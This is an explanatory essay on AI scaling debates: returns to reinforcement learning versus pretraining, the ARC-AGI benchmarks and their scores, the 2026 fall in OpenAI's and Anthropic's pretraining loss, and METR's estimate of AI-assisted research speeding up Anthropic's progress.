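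The charts Ord used also cover only one model, from the first generation of the method, on one test. OpenAI said that o3 had more than ten times o1's training compute, and o3 scored 6.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. The roughly tenfold increase in pretraining behind GPT-4.5 added 10 points. On these crude figures, Ord is right that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning helps less than a tenfold increase in pretraining, but the difference is not dramatic.

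The largest public study of this is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 chip-hours. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve as compute increases, with slow initial gains, a steep middle and a ceiling. Many changes to the recipe affected only how quickly a model approached the ceiling, but some raised it, as did using a larger base model. One of their larger models outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Gains from a given recipe on a given model therefore level off eventually, but a developer can postpone this by improving the recipe or the model.

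The slowdown Ord expected had not appeared by the end of 2025, though his prediction was about what would come next. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* observes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and credits almost all of OpenAI's progress between them to post-training and the shift to reasoning. That is a long period of improvement for a method that was supposed to offer a single easy jump. Models from 2026 can't settle the question because their pretraining losses also fell.

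### Why GPT-4.5 is weak evidence against size

The argument that GPT-4.5 showed the limits of size began before its release. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collected reports that all three leading companies were disappointed with their latest large training runs. One report concerned Orion, which OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5. Orion was better than earlier models, but it reportedly improved on them much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. That comparison is unfair, because by OpenAI's numbering GPT-4.5 was only half a generation.

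Anthropic had also announced a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and then stopped mentioning it. SemiAnalysis, a research firm quoted by Understanding AI, reported that the model had performed well and that Anthropic was using it to produce training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei later denied that a larger model had played any part in training that Sonnet. Whatever happened in this case, a company can have a good large model and choose not to sell it.

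Large models are expensive to run. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus, $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. OpenAI charged $150 for GPT-4.5, fifteen times its price for GPT-4o. OpenAI was also short of chips, and Altman said at the launch that subscribers on the cheaper paid plan would have to wait until more arrived. A model this expensive to run is also poorly suited to reinforcement learning, which consists largely of having the model write answers, sixteen or more for every problem.

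*AI in 2025*, a review of that year's progress, concludes that larger pretraining runs probably did work or would have worked. The large models were too hard to serve, and at the margin a developer gained about 30 times as much by spending on post-training instead. The figure is a rough guess, but DeepSeek's 5% of extra computing time makes it believable. The review also predicts that this advantage will shrink, and developers will return to pretraining, if reinforcement learning scales as badly as Ord thinks.

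GPT-4.5 is evidence against the parameters-only reading of scaling, and weaker evidence against the fixed-recipe reading. Someone who had insisted in 2023 on using only next-token prediction would have reached o3's abilities much later and at far greater expense. The comparison is equally consistent with the steady-invention reading, where reinforcement learning can be counted as an unusually good improvement, and with the view that the field needed a new paradigm and found one in 2024.

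OpenAI never released a GPT-4.5 trained to reason as thoroughly as o3, which would have completed the comparison. On Epoch's scale, GPT-4o scores 127, GPT-4.5 scores 137 and o3 scores 149, so adding the two gains would put such a model at 159, above GPT-5's 150. It might have scored higher if reinforcement learning works best on a strong base model, or lower if both improvements would have helped with the same questions. Developers have since returned to improving the base model as well, and OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026.

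## ARC-AGI: tests designed to resist scaling

Developers can raise their scores on most benchmarks by training on more of the relevant material. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a test on which that should not work. He argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce it by building in knowledge by hand, as programmers did with chess openings, or by supplying so much training data that few situations are new to the system. Either method can make a system good at a task without making it better at learning other tasks.

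Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his formula is:

intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalisation) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Difficulty of generalisation is how much a task differs from what the system encountered while learning. Suppose two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. They are equally skilled, but by this definition the player who needed 50 games is far more intelligent.

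In *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Chollet gave an evolutionary reason for this emphasis. If the world were predictable enough, our genes could have encoded a complete set of behaviours. Instead, people are born knowing very little but able to learn unfamiliar things quickly.

### An ARC puzzle

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now ARC-AGI-1), consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and then a new "before" grid. The solver has to work out the rule and produce the matching "after" grid.

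In one public puzzle, the first pair has a black grid on which green squares surround two black squares. In the "after" grid those two squares are yellow, and everything else is the same. In other pairs, green lines wander across a larger grid. Where a line has a gap, the black squares beside it stay black. Where it closes into a loop, the squares inside turn yellow. The new grid contains both loops and broken lines. (The answer is to colour the inside of every closed loop yellow and change nothing else.)

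People spend about 30 seconds on a typical puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests, and its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains why more training data should not help. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising other puzzles is useless, and a handful of examples is too few to find statistical patterns. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside.

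### Five years of larger models, then o3

For years, making models larger barely improved their scores on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4 scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-3 despite roughly a hundredfold increase in pretraining.

Other methods did better. The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Such a program learns very little, so it was already possible to raise a score on ARC-AGI-1 with search instead of data. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the top score rose from 33% to 55.5% in the 2024 competition. Some entrants had a model write programs that reproduced the examples. Others used test-time training, which trains the model briefly on each puzzle's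 examples before it answers.

In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of its reasoning model o3 on 100 private puzzles. The costs below are estimates based on later retail prices.

| | 6 attempts per puzzle | 1,024 attempts per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Tokens written in total | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. Both runs averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt, but the expensive run made 170 times as many attempts, which added 12 points. Most of o3's improvement over GPT-4o appeared with just six attempts, so it came from what o3 had learned to do with a long answer.

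OpenAI had also trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside the company could tell how much the training helped. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model.

Chollet concluded that "architecture is everything", that no amount of extra compute would have got these results from GPT-4, and that further progress would depend on new ideas. He guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning while a second model judges them. But DeepSeek's R1-Zero worked without a separate search program, and o3's architecture in the usual sense was probably much like GPT-4o's. The main changes were in the training and the length of the answers.

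Chollet's point about size has held up well. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 the latest language models still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 if they could not reason before answering. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 87.5% on the test in August, the same as o3's most expensive run. The Qwen model has 27 billion parameters, less than a sixth as many as GPT-3.

### ARC-AGI-2: more steps per puzzle

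ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new test kept the grid format but used puzzles that combine several rules or apply them in sequence. More than 400 untrained people tried them, taking about five minutes per puzzle on average. Chollet had expected o3 to score under 30%, and in May *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that it scored about 3%.

The best entry in that year's competition, from a team at NVIDIA, scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle with a model of only 4 billion parameters. The team combined test-time training with a large set of machine-made puzzles. By December, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize (2025). Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 95.8% in November. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC methods, finds that systems with similar scores can differ more than a thousandfold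 in efficiency.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) credits much of the progress in 2025 to refinement loops, in which a system proposes an answer, checks it and revises it. ARC puzzles suit this method because a system can test a proposed rule on the example pairs, and a rule that fails to reproduce them must be wrong. The loop can run inside a reasoning model's chain of thought or in separate software. Even very small networks can use it, by repeatedly passing a draft answer through their layers.

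Free checking of answers also makes it easy to train models on imitation puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, discard the wrong answers and learn from the rest, millions of times over. ARC Prize believes this has happened with both of the first two tests, whether or not developers intended it. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think once received grids of numbers with no mention of ARC or colours, yet in its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. That is good evidence that Gemini's training included ARC material, but it doesn't show how much this material raised its score.

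### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a square. No one explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least some people can solve each game at first sight, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

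The score measures how few actions a model needs. For each level it completes:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who finished the level. A model that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human baseline, so a model could complete every level just inside that limit and still score only 4%.

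Squaring could therefore make steady progress look sudden, as all-or-nothing marking did with GPT-3's arithmetic. A model that went from taking four times as many actions as humans to twice as many, and then to the same number, would score 6%, 25% and 100%. But this probably explains little of what followed, because ARC Prize found that frontier models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

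The table gives scores on private games. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score at launch. The GPT-5.5 score comes from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The scores for the November models come from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger thezvi, and from ARC Prize's announcement, which thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
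|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ in what the model retains. In the standard one, according to ARC Prize, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses the developer's own tools, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise the history when it gets long.

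OpenAI argued for the adapted setup in July, in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. Its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and GPT-5.6 Sol struggled to learn over time when the test software discarded that reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the new score of 38.3% with the official 7.8%, which is nearly a fivefold difference. OpenAI claimed a threefold one, probably because it was comparing scores on the easier public games, where Sol had previously scored 13.3%.

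ARC Prize prefers the standard setup for comparing companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with it. But people playing the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapted setup seems fairer for comparing AI with people.

### What produced the jump on the games

Memory accounts for a large part of GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for six levels of reasoning effort. Scores range from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted one, where the lowest score came with reasoning set to "none". With reasoning off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain at that setting probably comes from a fuller record of the game.

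Software written for the games can help weaker models even more. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan their moves. Claude Opus 4.8, with Fable 5 taking over the games it did badly on, reached 99% on the public games. Opus 4.8 had scored about 1.5% on the official test.

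The 99% score is for public games, which are easier and which anyone can study while writing the software. ARC Prize had earlier hired researchers to build software around three of the public games and then tried it on the others. The software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game but left it at 0% in another. OpenAI's two memory settings are more general, and the adapted setup that uses them works on private games.

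The models themselves also improved. In the standard setup, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them.

Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's jump to 30.2% either. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests the jump came from data and reinforcement learning aimed at this kind of game. It also notes that Opus 5 improved less on Witness, a private puzzle set that ARC Prize does not run.

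ARC Prize's results for two models also suggest that some of the gains are specific to each test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they score 83.9% and 81.7% respectively on ARC-AGI-2. On the games, Sonnet scores 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. ARC Prize lists adapted scores for some models, so differences in setup may explain some of the gap. But if the grid puzzles measured a general ability to learn, models with nearly equal scores on them should not be this far apart on the games.

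### Did progress need a new method?

Chollet's claim that progress came only when the method changed fits the ARC-AGI-1 results well. Scores rose 5 points over four years as pretrained models grew larger, then another 70 with the first models trained to reason at length. This is some of the clearest evidence against the view that scaling up a fixed recipe is enough.

Chollet's claim fits the later tests poorly. As ARC-AGI-2 scores rose from o3's 3% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 95.8%, no developer announced a change as large as the arrival of reasoning models. Companies improved the base models, did more reinforcement learning, and gave models better ways to check and keep track of their work. If refinement loops or preserved memory count as new methods, then almost any improvement would confirm the claim, just as almost any improvement can confirm the steady-invention reading.

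Defenders of scaling see the ARC-AGI tests as part of the cycle of falling barriers that Scott Alexander described after GPT-3. Each test has lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 about fifteen months, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months in the adapted setup. Looking at GPT-5.6's 7.8% score in July, Alberto wrote that the games would be beaten by the end of the year if the trend continued. According to remarks quoted in a Hacker News thread, Chollet had expected ARC-AGI-3 to last about a year, depending on how directly developers targeted it.

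ARC Prize also wrongly predicted that even if models solved the games, they would need many more actions than people. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average.

So the defenders of scaling are right about the last two tests if "the same approach" includes reinforcement learning and long reasoning. If it means pretraining alone, ARC-AGI-1 is evidence against their view.

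### What a quickly beaten test can show

A high score disproves the claim that this kind of system could not do the task. GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game, and it invented a compact notation to keep track of them. Critics who thought language models could only retrieve stored patterns now have to explain how it does this on private games that ARC Prize designed to differ from the public ones.

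The score doesn't show that Astra learns more efficiently than people by Chollet's full definition. His formula divides by all of a system's prior knowledge and experience, but the action count starts when the game does, so it excludes Astra's training on more text than anyone could read, and perhaps on many similar games. The count also excludes money. The adapted run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt.

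Scores would also rise fast if developers had trained for the test, so speed alone doesn't show that models have become better at learning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class. Thezvi's account of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests how narrow that aptitude can be. The model scored 100% on games whose goal it had to infer, but thezvi finds it very bad at working out what a user wants. That is one blogger's judgment, but ARC Prize also says that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

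In 2024 Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, a criterion that doesn't depend on any single test. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended invention for the next version of ARC-AGI. In *GPT-6 Astra*, Alberto expects that version in early 2027.

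## The fall in pretraining loss in 2026: more scale or better ideas?

GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, also predicts text much better than OpenAI's earlier models. In his November 2026 essay for OpenAI, Pachocki published the pretraining losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures each loss on the same sample of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. He chose this measure because the company relies on it most to judge pretraining.

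The table combines his account of what appeared at each level with more exact losses from 机器之心.

| Model | Loss | What appeared, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 0.91 | Productive reasoning in written steps |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 0.876 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 0.761 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics, at about this loss |
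| Unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.732 | – |

Apart from GPT-4.5, the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. thezvi dates the new improvement from GPT-5.3.

These differences are larger than they look. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a loss 0.15 lower means that the model gives the correct token about 1.16 times as much probability, on average. Over a passage of 100 tokens, this compounds, and the model gives the whole passage about 3 million times as much probability.

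Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham at METR, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fitting method, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

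### The mathematics results

OpenAI had tested its models on open math problems for more than a year. Pachocki writes that the groundbreaking results began when the company upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Solutions to questions he and his colleagues had long thought about then appeared one after another in a Slack thread.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. In December, Techkoll reported that an OpenAI model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture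 in four dimensions. The conjecture says, roughly, that any smooth four-dimensional space with the topology of a sphere is also equivalent to the ordinary sphere for the purposes of calculus.

It is harder to say how much of this came from the lower loss. Thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the timing but points out that everything else was improving too. The Navier–Stokes agents worked for a combined hundred years or so, so inference compute clearly mattered. A newer model usually has newer post-training as well. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how an older base model would have done with the same post-training and number of agents.

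Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in two or three months if the loss kept falling at the 2026 rate, or in about a year and a half at the earlier rate.

### How much compute would the fall take?

Under a standard scaling law, the yearly fall in loss should shrink over time. If compute grows fourfold every year and loss follows Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of −0.050, each year's loss is 4^−0.05, or about 0.933, times the previous year's. A loss that starts at 0.91 therefore falls by 0.061 in the first year, 0.057 in the second and 0.053 in the third. If loss suddenly starts falling faster, that needs an explanation, such as a burst of extra compute or better methods.

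The same law gives a rough idea of how large that burst would have to be. For a fall from 0.87, just below GPT-4.5's level, to 0.76:

compute multiple = (0.87 ÷ 0.76)^(1/0.05) = (0.87 ÷ 0.76)^20 ≈ 15

This assumes that an exponent fitted to small models and web text in 2020 also holds for frontier models and OpenAI's code. It also assumes that the developer always picks the best model size and that the loss has no floor. The table shows how much an arbitrary floor of 0.5 would matter.

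| Assumed floor | Exponent | Compute needed to go from 0.87 to 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 15 times |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | about 1,200 times |
| 0.5 | one sixth | about 8 times |

Adding a floor to the scaling law raises the requirement enormously if the exponent stays the same. But scaling laws with a floor usually have a larger exponent, so the answer could be below 15 or far above it.

The factor of 15 refers to effective compute, so OpenAI could have reached it with 15 times as many operations, with methods 15 times as efficient, or by combining five times the operations with methods three times as efficient. OpenAI has not published the training compute or parameter counts of these models, so the loss series alone doesn't show how much of the fall came from scale and how much from ideas. We can't use it to test the parameters-only reading at all.

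The 2026 fall in loss looks less extraordinary over a longer period. By the same formula with no floor, the fall from GPT-3.5's 0.99 to GPT-6.2's 0.761 needs about 190 times as much effective compute, or about 3.7-fold growth a year over four years. That is close to the 3.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured for training compute alone. The slow fall before 2026 corresponds to effective compute growing only about 1.6-fold a year. On these assumptions, OpenAI's base models fell far behind the growth in compute and then caught up.

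### Two years of work released together

The LessWrong user gw argues for that explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). According to gw, it is basically common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph. In gw's view, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements made by people, and then used the computing power it had built up in a few successively larger runs. Outside estimates are that the largest training runs last three to four months, which is consistent with the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2.

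This is plausible. If OpenAI's available compute had grown 3.6-fold a year while its base models did not get bigger, after two years it would have had about 13 times as much compute as it was using. That is nearly the 15-fold increase in the simplest calculation, and it requires no new ideas. OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and for reinforcement learning, so it probably had less to spare for pretraining, but two years of better methods could have made up the difference.

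In a footnote, OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and less to automation, though AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models. OpenAI doesn't say there how much came from research and how much from compute.

gw's explanation implies that the fall in loss should slow again once the backlog is used up. It had not clearly slowed by November. The unreleased model's loss was 0.029 below GPT-6.2's, more than a year's improvement at the old rate. A return to roughly the old rate in 2027 would be good evidence for gw's explanation.

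### Could the measurement be wrong?

According to thezvi, Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Because the test set is a small sample of one company's code, better scores on it may also reflect a narrow kind of improvement. Keeping the test files out of training doesn't keep out similar code, and a model trained on more similar code could score better without being better at much else.

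Thezvi also raises a problem with tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for the change. Suppose the new tokens were 5% longer on average. The same text would contain fewer of them, so an equally good model would have a loss per token about 5% higher, 0.956 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement hidden by the change of units. This kind of error would make the years before 2026 look flatter than they were, but it wouldn't create the fall in 2026.

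A result from Microsoft is some evidence that the fall is real. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base on the same data with the same tokenizer and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. So a second company has gone well below GPT-4.5's loss. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the figure, suggested that companies with different tokenizers should report loss per byte of text instead of per token.

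### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses on 4 December 2026 in response to Pachocki. Only their changes over time can be compared with OpenAI's, and only loosely. The table gives a selection from 机器之心, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Date | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
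| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

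A preview of Claude Mythos had already reached a loss of 0.250 in April 2026. From Claude 1 to that preview, the loss fell by about 0.020 a year. Fable 5.2's loss was 0.013 lower than the preview's, a somewhat faster fall. The unreleased model from November was 0.025 below the preview after seven months, about twice the earlier pace. The acceleration is clearest in the unreleased models, and part of it could come from how Anthropic dates them. Released models are plotted at their release dates. If unreleased models are plotted at the end of training, they appear earlier on the chart than they would if dated by release.

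METR thinks Anthropic's loss probably fell faster in 2026 than before, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR's partial explanation is that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This fits gw's account of OpenAI, since a company that had kept improving its base models would have had less of a backlog to release.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan says algorithms have improved so fast that this progress now accounts for most of the growth in models' ability, and that a model's loss is a much better guide to its ability than the total compute used to train it. He thinks a developer might even stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, a level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. If he is right, Anthropic has been doing more to improve its models than scaling up a fixed recipe.

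But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A small final training run may depend on an enormous number of earlier ones. In that case the company still has to scale up, but it uses much of the extra compute to find better methods rather than to train the model it releases.

### Why the capability indices show no sharp break

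METR finds no break in either Epoch's capability index or its own at the time when OpenAI's base models appear to have started improving seven times as fast, though one might expect such a change to speed up benchmark scores as well. On Anthropic's version of the index, OpenAI's scores even rose more slowly in the later period. From GPT-4o to o3 they rose by 22 points in eleven months, about 24 a year, with almost no change in loss. From o3 to GPT-6.2 they rose by 27 points in nineteen months, about 17 a year, while the loss fell by 0.141.

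Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a METR research note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. A model's score depends on how good its base model is and how effectively it uses extra output tokens. Both indices let models write long answers. OpenAI could therefore have gained mainly from better use of long answers in 2024 and 2025, and more from better base models in 2026, while the total rose steadily. The note presents this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

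One finding supports them. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan acknowledged that, according to OpenAI's own work, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning as their loss falls. An index that limited every model to short answers would be a better test. If the hypothesis is right, scores on that index should have risen unusually fast in 2026.

The fall in loss may also exaggerate how much the models improved. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. If every fall of 0.028 added 10 points, the fall from o3 to GPT-6.2 would have added about 50 points, nearly twice the actual gain. This comparison is crude, because the number of points gained for a given fall in loss may not be constant. But it is a good reason to doubt that models improved seven times faster just because loss fell seven times faster.

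### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR had already found a different kind of acceleration at Anthropic. METR's staff measured progress mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which includes the effects of post-training. They worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, looked at internal data and held about fifteen interviews.

METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blog post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that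 its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Compute kept growing, so it may still have contributed a great deal to progress. But if it grew no faster than before, something else must explain the acceleration.

Doubling the pace of progress without faster growth in training compute would take a large improvement in algorithms. By Epoch's figures, the industry's training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and its algorithms improve 3-fold. If scores rise by the same amount with each doubling of effective compute, doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth into one. Training compute would still supply only one year of its growth, so algorithms would have to supply two years of their own gains and the missing year of compute growth, or about a 32-fold improvement (3 × 3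 × 3.6).

METR had a similar reason for expecting no marked acceleration. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report, explains that research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, so a clear speed-up would probably need a remarkable increase in some other input. The obvious candidate for that input was AI's own work on research.

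### How much did AI contribute?

METR estimated that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. METR stressed that the estimate was very uncertain and that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

The public evidence for the 80% is thin. In informal Slack polls, employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

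ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions in METR's report, saying a detailed account could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Outsiders can compare the 1.9 with published scores but have to take the 80% largely on trust.

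An earlier METR test had more modest results. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 per run to improve it on their own. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 found a real speed-up of about 1% and Opus 4.8 found about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found none. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI ideas were usable, though many weren't very original.

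This suggests that AI mostly sped up work on people's ideas, at least until the middle of 2026. It is consistent with the Anthropic assessment, because Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, with people choosing the direction, and had newer models than those in the speedrun.

### Or did reasoning training arrive late?

The acceleration at Anthropic could also be due to a late start on large-scale reasoning training, as nostalgebraist suggested. If reasoning training had doubled the rate of progress at the frontier and AI-assisted research had doubled it again, progress there should now be four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company sped up once, by about the same factor.

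METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this account, since a company that was catching up would accelerate more than the industry overall. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make later growth look fast by comparison.

But Nostalgebraist's account doesn't explain everything. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and hardly affects pretraining loss, so it can't be why Anthropic's unreleased base models improved faster in 2026. The index scores of those models also suggest that progress kept speeding up. Adding them to the released models raised the estimated rate of progress from about 1.7 times the old rate to 1.9 times.

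Model size is another possible cause. Dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that the scores also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models than Opus. After the jump, the trend is 1.63 times as steep as before. This would mean that some of the apparent acceleration came from a single increase in scale. Late reasoning training, a larger model and AI assistance could all have contributed, and there are too few public scores to separate their effects.

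### When AI supplies the ideas

Until recently, companies bought chips to get scale and hired researchers to get ideas. If AI systems can do research, more compute can also produce more ideas. OpenAI's Boaz Barak, quoted by thezvi, describes a feedback loop in which clever ideas lower the loss, a lower loss means a better model, and "better models are better at coming up with clever ideas".

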